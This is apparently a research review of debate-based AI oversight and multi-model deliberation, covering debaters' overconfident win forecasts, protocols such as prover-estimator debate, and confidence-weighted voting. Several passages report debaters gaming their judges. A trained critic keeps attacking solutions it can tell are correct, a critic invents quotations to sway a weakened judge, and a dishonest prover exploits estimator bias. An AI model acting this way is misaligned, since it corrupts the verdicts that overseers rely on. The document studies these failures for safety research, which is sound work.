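The experiment needs one judge model with fixed instructions. The judge should see the speeches but not the win reports, and read each debate many times in both orders. If it chose the Proposition in 14 of 20 readings, the Proposition's chance of winning with that judge would be about 70 percent. Comparing the win reports with this chance tests their accuracy better than comparing them with a single verdict. If nearly every debate came out close to 50 percent, the experimenters would need less evenly matched debaters, because there would be little to forecast.

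Experimenters can create uneven debates by handicapping a randomly chosen copy, for instance by instructing it to leave its opponent's best argument unanswered. They should first confirm that the handicap makes the judge less likely to choose that copy. A good remedy should then lower the handicapped copy's report and might raise its opponent's.

Experimenters should also compare the remedies on the same speeches. Prasad and Nguyen ran new debates for each prompt, so a prompt could have changed what the debaters wrote as well as how they rated it. Experimenters could instead run a debate without any remedy, pause it after each speech, copy the conversation once for each remedy, and ask for a report in each copy. They would then discard the copies and continue the original. Every request should name the judge, show the same sample of its earlier verdicts, and explain the quadratic rule.

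The remedies would have to beat some very simple forecasts:

- **Always 50** earns 75 tokens on average.
- **The usual result for each side** can earn more. With a judge that chose the Opposition in 71.7 percent of debates, as Prasad and Nguyen's jury did, reporting that figure for the Opposition and 28.3 for the Proposition would earn 79.7.
- **Plain reports minus a constant** would show whether a remedy does more than lower the numbers. The experimenters should calculate the constant from one half of the debates and apply it to the other half.

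Beating the last of these is the most important test. Researchers should also compare the debaters with a fresh copy of the model that has no side. If that copy forecasts much better from the same speeches, the speeches contain information that the debaters are failing to use. If it does no better than always forecasting 50, the model may not be able to predict this judge at all, and no change to the debaters' prompt is likely to help.

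Sixty debates would be too few, because even if the reports were unrelated to the result, the winner could easily have given the higher report in anywhere from 37 to 63 percent of them. With 600 debates, that range would narrow to 46 to 54 percent. Prasad and Nguyen put their total computing cost at about $13, so 600 debates should be affordable even with newer models and repeated judging.

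## What does this mean for debate as a way to oversee AI?

Improving models' forecasts of whether they will win is worthwhile only if somebody relies on those forecasts. In *debate-based oversight*, two AI systems argue so that a less capable judge can reach the right answer. In most versions, the judge reads the speeches but never sees a forecast.

### How the method works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

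1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of passports, but can check how long the express service takes.

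Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, and developers can use the verdicts as a reward in training. Irving and colleagues tested a small version with a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's answer 88.9 percent of the time.

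Debate could also let a weak judge settle a question far beyond its own ability. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. She then has to split that total into a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks. After about 20 halvings a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

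### The case against relying on overconfident debaters

The results on win reports suggest an argument against the method:

1. Oversight by debate needs debaters that can tell when they are losing.
2. Debaters with an assigned side can't tell.
3. Oversight by debate therefore suffers.

The claim that assigned debaters can't tell when they are losing goes further than the evidence. The confidence reports that Prasad and Nguyen collected were too high on average, but they may still have been lower for the losing side, and nobody has checked this against reliable verdicts. The ten models were also following prompts, and nobody had trained them on debate results.

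But suppose the claim is true. Whether it matters depends on who uses the debaters' estimates, and that varies between protocols (the rules for running a debate):

| Protocol | What a debater has to estimate | Who uses the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sides, no concession | Nothing | Nobody |
| Debaters may concede or choose a side | Whether its side can win, or whether the other side is right | The debater |
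| The judge sees the debaters' confidence | How strong its own case is | The judge |
| Prover-estimator debate | How likely the opponent's claims are to be true | Whoever calculates the rewards |

### Fixed sides and no concession

If debaters must argue for their side to the end and nobody asks them to forecast the result, there is no reported forecast to affect the verdict. A debater could misjudge its chances completely and still make the best available case. It might waste words on a poor argument, but only if it ranks its arguments wrongly, and overrating them all by the same amount doesn't change their order.

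*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this kind of debate as part of a study with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

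Judges who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, while those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. The debate percentages suggest a group of 92 people, so the true figure after debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 68 percent. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

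The human judges were right more often when they were confident. Among those who read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 percent chose the correct statement. Among those at least 75 percent confident, 74.0 percent did.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which could be due to chance, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. All these judges read debates from the same set, so the differences must come from the judges rather than the debaters' confidence.

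Rewarding debaters for winning can also help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after such training.

### When debaters may concede

Irving and colleagues give debaters one decision that depends on a forecast. A debater can resign when it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. An overconfident debater would resign too late or not at all, which wastes the judge's time but shouldn't change the verdict. Too little confidence would be worse, because an honest debater that resigned too early would lose to a dishonest one.

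Concessions are more valuable if the judge can learn from them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback to train one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the eight votes, and the critic's was the rest.

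In one version, the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack every solution. The rewards can explain this without overconfidence. A critic that concedes usually gets almost no reward, while one that attacks gets some whenever the judge makes a mistake, so attacking is the better strategy even if the critic is certain that the solution is right. The model was capable of recognising correct solutions, since the critic learned to classify solutions accurately in a separate experiment that rewarded it for doing so.

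Debate worked reasonably well without concessions. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an answer checker replaced the judge. The judge also stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic. But the researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing long ones.

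The forecast would matter if conceding earned some reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.3 for a concession. A debater should then concede when its chance of winning is below 30 percent. If it overrates every chance by 25 percentage points, the average excess at the end of the plain self-debates, it will concede only when its true chance is below 5 percent. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early experiments and got no better results than without a critic, though they don't say whether overconfidence was the reason.

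Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question is too hard to answer. An overconfident debater would probably miss many chances to do so.

### When debaters may choose a side

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic choose whether to agree with a proposer. The proposer, one copy of a model, answered a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. The critic, another copy, read the answer and decided whether it was correct. Both then gave speeches, and a weaker judge gave its verdict. The researchers compared this with a format in which only the proposer argued. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which weights its performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, and recorded how often it checked the answer itself when it reached a correct verdict.

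| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but it remains significant. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in the three pairings where debate helped, and about as good in the other two. For this protocol, that gives some support to the claim that oversight needs debaters who can judge their own position, since a critic that can't tell whether its objection is sound can do little to help the judge. But five pairings are too few to be sure, and the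 ones where debate helped also involved the more capable models.

Unlike the debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, these critics had no assigned side. Their mistakes were mostly agreeing with incorrect answers. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Developers using debate to label answers could therefore leave out the later speeches, which is when the assigned debaters became more confident.

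A debater that chooses its own side has to predict which side will win before it has one to defend, so it may not be as overconfident as debaters who are assigned a side. But predicting the judge well can be a problem if it leads the debater to choose a side it doesn't believe. This often happened in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* when Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described the judge to the models. More encouragingly, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that a weak judge was less likely to amplify wrong answers when one debater chose its answer and another had to oppose it than when a single adviser chose an answer and argued for it.

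### When the judge sees the debaters' confidence

Some arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, and an opponent could make such an argument look bad by attacking any one piece. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Overconfidence would then put a debater at a disadvantage, as long as the judge noticed it.

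Showing the judge each debater's overall estimate of its chance of winning would be riskier. If both sides reported 75, the numbers would cancel out, but some models, such as QwQ-32B, tend to report higher numbers than others. A judge that took the numbers at face value would lean towards those models before weighing any argument.

Nobody appears to have tested this with win reports. The nearest evidence is from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which made one of two competing answers sound more confident. With ordinary instructions, the AI judges' verdicts shifted towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 8 to 14 points under a second set of instructions and at most 2 under a third, so the choice of instructions could remove most of the problem. These judges were comparing answers, not reading a debate. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025)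 can't isolate the effect of confidence, because it set a confident and emotive false answer against a neutral true one.

People may be less sensitive than AI judges to confident wording. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges were right 87.3 percent of the time with or without words that signalled certainty, and 87.0 percent of the time with words that signalled doubt, while such wording biased the AI judges. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), changing only how one side's case was presented moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

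### When the rules use probabilities

The example with the prime numbers assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong, but often he can't. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice could still claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

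*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim too, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

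If Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, her reward in the last round is the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) minus his probability. If she said it was too high, her reward is his probability minus the truth value. Both rewards are multiplied by a scaling factor, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims replace the human judgement, so being inconsistent also lowers his reward.

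Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true, and also says that exactly one is false, so the argument as a whole fails. If a person judged the subclaims directly and Alice said "too low" about one of them, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain would be zero, so Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

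Now suppose Bob is biased against his opponent and gives each subclaim a probability of only 60 percent. Alice says "too low" again. She gains 0.4 nine times in ten and loses 0.6 once, for an average gain of 0.3, which equals Bob's bias. Bob's probabilities can therefore be wrong on individual claims, as long as Alice can't predict the errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses, provided she makes only a few subclaims at a time.

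The protocol also requires arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To remove the majority, one would have to overturn a quarter of those studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If every way of splitting an argument is unstable, an honest prover can lose, because the protocol can't distinguish its argument from a false one. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the original definition of stability.)

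The room for bias is small. With *d* levels of subclaims below the original question, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1).

For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1/256, or about 0.004. The opening excess in the plain self-debates was 14 points. If the estimator's probabilities in the last round had a predictable bias of that size, a dishonest prover could earn 0.14 in that round, about 36 times as much. Training might then teach the prover to look for the estimator's biases more than to tell the truth.

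The estimator has to rate its opponent's claims, not its own chance of winning, so Prasad and Nguyen's results don't show how large its bias would be. But if debaters give their opponent's speeches too little weight, as the rise in their reported chances of winning suggests, the estimator might start out rating the prover's subclaims too low. Training could correct this, because the prover benefits from every bias it can find, whereas the debaters who reported their chances of winning had no opponent who could benefit from bias in those reports.

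### Who does the weighing, and what happens afterwards

Defenders of debate can reply that they never expected debaters to be fair. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assumes that the judge can't simply trust the experts, and has them argue against each other. Courts work similarly. The law students in Spamann's exercise overrated their assigned case, but a court doesn't ask the lawyers to predict its verdict.

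This is a good reply when the sides are fixed, but it depends heavily on the judge. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge checked far fewer answers once it had a critic, and it tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a second round, in which the solver could answer, partly made up for this weakness.

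The reply also covers only the debate itself. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, a system can simply give its answer, with no debate. A user might then ask how reliable the answer is or what its weakest point is, and no opponent would be there to correct what the system says. If training rewarded only winning, it would have given the system no incentive to learn to judge its own case. If a system reports an 80 percent chance of winning while it is losing, its assessment of its own case is unreliable.

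We don't know whether a debater stays overconfident once it no longer has a side, or whether training on verdicts reduces or increases its overconfidence. The critic learned to classify solutions, which suggests that a model can judge an answer better than its behaviour in a debate implies. Developers who want an honest assessment should therefore ask a copy of the model that has no side, and reward it for accuracy, instead of asking the debater.

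Prover-estimator debate is the most exposed to overconfidence, because biased probabilities directly change the rewards. But training under its rules should also push the estimator to correct those biases. Protocols that reward concessions or let a critic choose its stance are also exposed, because they lose useful information when a debater misjudges its position. Showing the judge each debater's confidence does harm mainly when one side exaggerates more than the other. Overconfidence doesn't affect debate with fixed sides and no concessions unless someone asks a debater about its own answer.

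## What does this mean for groups of models that deliberate?

In debate-based oversight, a judge decides the verdict, but a group of deliberating models often has no judge and must combine its members' answers itself. Some groups use the members' stated confidence to do this, so a member that overstates its confidence can change the group's answer even if nobody finds its reasons convincing.

### Ways of combining answers

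A majority vote counts every member equally, regardless of confidence. A confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to more confident members, and an extreme version adopts the most confident member's answer. A group can also pass its members' answers and reasons to a final model, which writes the group's answer. How much confidence matters then depends on how the final model interprets it.

Confidence can also affect the outcome before the final count, because members may see each other's confidence scores while they deliberate. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* also requires a model's confidence to rise by more than a set amount before its revised answer replaces the original.

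### What two overconfident advocates can do

The usual way to combine independent opinions is to add their log-odds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely at the outset. A calibrated model gives X an 80 percent chance. Two other models have been told to defend Y, and each reports 83 percent confidence in it. They would report the same if Y were wrong, so their numbers carry no information. The log-odds of X come to

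ln(80/20) − 2 × ln(83/17) = 1.39 − 3.17 = −1.78,

which is a chance of about 14 percent. If the two advocates had honestly reported 50 percent, they would have added nothing, and X would have stayed at 80.

| Way of combining | Advocates report 83 | Advocates report 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Y | Y |
| Most confident member | Y | X |
| Adding log-odds | Y (X at 14%) | X (80%) |

Majority vote picks Y either way because it counts an assigned answer as the model's own opinion. The other two rules could prevent this mistake, but only if the advocates report their uncertainty accurately.

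Overconfidence does harm here only if one advocate is more overconfident than the other. If the advocates for X and Y both report 83 percent, their log-odds cancel and X stays at 80 percent. But in the plain self-debates, closing confidence in winning averaged 88.4 percent for QwQ-32B and 61.7 percent for DeepSeek's chat model, although each faced an equal opponent. If a group mistook these forecasts of who would win for evidence about the answer, X would fall from 80 to 46 percent with DeepSeek's model defending X and QwQ-32B defending Y. With the sides swapped, X would rise to 95 percent.

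The exaggeration has to be equal in log-odds rather than percentage points, because going from 80 to 95 percent moves the total about two and a half times as far as going from 50 to 65.

### Allowing for shared evidence

Adding log-odds also assumes that the members' opinions are independent. If two models are each 80 percent confident in the same answer, adding their log-odds gives 94 percent. But if they have read each other's reasoning, or learned from much the same text, they are partly repeating the same evidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* therefore multiplies the total by a discount fitted on questions with known answers. The tests covered 30 pairs of open models and five sets of questions. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would lower the combined confidence in the example above from 94 to 86 percent.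 When the models stated their own confidence, the discount cut the expected calibration error of one version of the method from 11.2 to 6.3 points.

A discount lowers the group's confidence in its answer but never changes the answer. In the example with the two advocates, it would raise X only from 14 to 24 percent. To fix this, the group has to correct each member's confidence before adding up the numbers. The researchers also did this, by fitting a curve for each model that converts its confidence into its actual success rate. Such a curve would turn the advocates' 83 into 50 if it were fitted to answers the models gave as advocates. A curve fitted to answers they chose freely could leave the 83 almost unchanged.

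### Does showing confidence help?

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* offers the most favourable evidence. GPT-4o mini deliberated with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four sets of questions, two of them in mathematics. The pair's accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 2.9 to 4.8 points, when the models saw each other's stated confidence corrected for overconfidence. With uncorrected confidence, accuracy rose in seven of the eight, and the average gain was 2.4 points instead of 3.6.

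Part of this gain may come from how the pairs settled disagreements. Without confidence scores, they chose between the two answers at random, but with scores they took the more confident model's answer. But each model's own final answers also improved, by an average of 3.3 points with corrected confidence, so the models evidently made some use of the scores.

Two other studies found little or no benefit from sharing confidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* reran the method with its own model pairs and a single round of discussion. The method did worse than the better of the two models working alone on four of the five sets of questions, and leaving out the confidence scores changed the results by less than one point on every set. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave groups of models logic puzzles in which some characters always tell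 the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Showing the members each other's confidence raised the share of characters they identified correctly by an estimated 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could be zero.

The mixed results make sense if confidence helps only when the member that is right is more confident than the others. In one of the GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 experiments, confidence was measured from uncorrected token probabilities. In the 99 cases where the models still disagreed after a round of discussion and one of them was right, the right one was more confident only 27 times, so choosing the more confident model would have been less accurate than choosing at random.

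### Training models to state and use confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by rewarding them for answering correctly and for giving high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. Five copies of a trained model then deliberated for five rounds and saw each other's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

Groups trained on confidence beat a simple majority vote of the untrained model in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. The largest gains, 6.2 and 5.0 points, came when Llama answered science questions from two tests that were not used in its training. But training on correct answers could help even if confidence didn't, so a fairer comparison is with models that learned to pick the best answer from a discussion without any reward for calibration. When both kinds of group started from a deliberately varied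 set of answers, the groups trained on confidence scored about 1.4 points higher on average.

The paper also proves that, in a simplified model of deliberation, belief in the correct answer rises on average if members give more weight to confident answers. The proof assumes that confident answers are more often right, which nobody has shown for debaters with assigned sides.

### Why discussion alone may add nothing

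The proof builds on a less encouraging result. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit of group deliberation comes from discussion and how much from having several answers to count. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
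| One model | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of open discussion, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of open discussion, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds with a central summariser | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Five rounds with a central summariser | 66.7 | 56.7 |

The groups did best when they voted without discussion. Groups with a central summariser, which rewrote the group's answer in each round, usually did worse than a single model. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 43 percent after two rounds with the summariser, compared with 99 percent by majority vote. A bad summary can lose a correct answer that most members had found.

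Choi and colleagues explain the result with an urn model. Suppose each of five members has an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each draws a ball, announces the answer and puts the ball back. Then every member adds a matching ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own. The share of right balls can rise to 73 percent if all five answers are right, or fall to 40 percent if all are wrong. On average, though, three are right, so each urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60 percent.

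A vote does help in this example. Five independent members who each have a 60 percent chance of being right will produce a correct majority 68.3 percent of the time. If they vote again after one round of discussion, this falls to 67.5 percent, because they have all heard the same answers and now tend to make the same mistakes.

This is a stricter kind of martingale than the rule for rational agents. When a rational agent receives real evidence, its belief in the true answer rises on average. The members in the urn model don't get this improvement because they only count each other's answers and never check the reasons.

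Discussion might help more where reasons are easy to check. When Wu and colleagues gave groups of models logic puzzles, the groups solved 17 percent of the four-character puzzles before discussion and 69 percent after it. A stronger model broke ties at the end, but the members' own answers also improved, from 35 to 77 percent correct. However, the discussion took the members through each puzzle one character at a time, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning and not from the exchange of views. Wu and colleagues did not compare the groups with models that did the same amount of reasoning alone.

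### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Unlike debaters with assigned sides, who never agree, deliberating models often agree too soon. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a well-known puzzle in which people see four cards and a rule and must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. A DeepSeek model played each participant, starting with the answer that person had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 percent of the human groups fully agreed by the end, compared with 85 percent of the model groups in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode.

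Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. With the original cards, 84 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the right answer and 12 percent on a wrong one. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which kept the logic of the puzzle but removed the familiar answer. Nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

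Members seem to reach agreement differently in chat mode and reasoning mode. When Shao hid the members' messages from each other, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 percent, so the members had mostly been following one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 percent, so those members had mostly arrived at the same answer separately. Anyone adding up their log-odds would treat that agreement as strong independent support. For five copies that each report 80 percent, the sum would give 99.9 percent. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, their agreement provides no more evidence than one copy's 80 percent.

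Models also tend to go along with a wrong majority. In the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4 percent of the cases where it began in a wrong majority, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6 percent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform less when the majority belongs to a different group from their own. But they do this by discounting the outsiders, not by checking the answer more carefully, so they would presumably discount outsiders who were right as well.

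### Does it help to assign a dissenter?

One remedy is to tell a member to disagree. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments with people, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity to a wrong majority from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that groups of models benefit most when members have fixed positions and a separate evaluator decides. But unlike Asch's ally, who was right, an assigned dissenter has to disagree even when the majority is right.

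*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* included a method in which one model answers, another must oppose it, and GPT-4o mini decides. This method was less accurate than ordinary discussion in seven of eight comparisons, and its accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average across all eight. The researchers noticed that the opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, and then kept defending them.

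Some of that loss may be due to GPT-4o mini, since the ordinary discussions ended in a vote. The study also tested a free discussion in which GPT-4o mini summarised the result, and forced opposition was only 1.7 points worse than that on average. It was worse in six comparisons and better in two, both on the same set of competition mathematics problems. Perhaps a forced objection is more useful when the other model can check it line by line, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the evidence for this is weak.

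Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, compared assigned and free positions more cleanly, using recent models. Pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discussed opinion questions from international surveys. Qian then went back to 300 points in the recorded discussions and gave one model an instruction, hidden from the other, to oppose the message it was answering.

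| | Free reply | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Other model then strongly agrees | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Other model then leans towards disagreeing | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Other model changes its answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The forced objection made the other model argue back, but it rarely changed that model's answer. It lowered Qwen's support for its own earlier statement from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while Inkling's barely moved. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the test can't show whether the few changes were improvements. The results suggest that assigning a dissenter prolongs a disagreement but does little to settle it.

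Models may easily give up an answer they didn't work out themselves, which could explain why Shao's models were agreeable and Qian's were stubborn. Qian's models had worked out their own answers, while Shao's had received someone else's. In Shao's main experiment, the members kept the answer they had received in only 35 percent of cases in chat mode and 17 percent in reasoning mode.

A dissenter's confidence is also harder to interpret. Keramati and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o mini argue that an essay deserved a particular score and another criticise the argument, then had a different model rate the reasoning of both. The supporter's token probabilities correlated with its ratings at 0.34, and the critic's at only 0.18. Both figures probably overstate the relationship, because each is an average of the strongest correlations found among many ways of summarising the probabilities. The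 researchers didn't report whether the probabilities predicted the right score.

A group that includes an assigned dissenter can keep the dissenter's arguments but leave its vote and confidence out of the count. The group could also ask that model for its own answer before assigning it the role, and count that answer instead. In the example with the two advocates for Y, leaving out their numbers would keep X at 80 percent.

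### How much carries over from assigned sides?

The results on win reports are a direct reason to distrust the stated confidence of any group member that must defend a position. They are much weaker evidence about groups whose members can change their answers. Those members haven't been told to win, and they report confidence in an answer rather than in winning, so the averages from Prasad and Nguyen's debates don't show how inflated their confidence would be.

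Own-text preference is the part most likely to carry over to deliberating groups, because every member writes an answer, whether or not it is assigned a side. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it on the kind of question that researchers often give to such groups. If it were equally strong in every model, it would largely cancel out when two members disagreed. But it was slight in one Llama model and very strong in one Qwen model. If those two disagreed and the group followed the more confident one, Qwen would often win just because it more strongly prefers its own text. A group of different models therefore has to correct each member's confidence separately. Copies of one model should share roughly the same bias, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.
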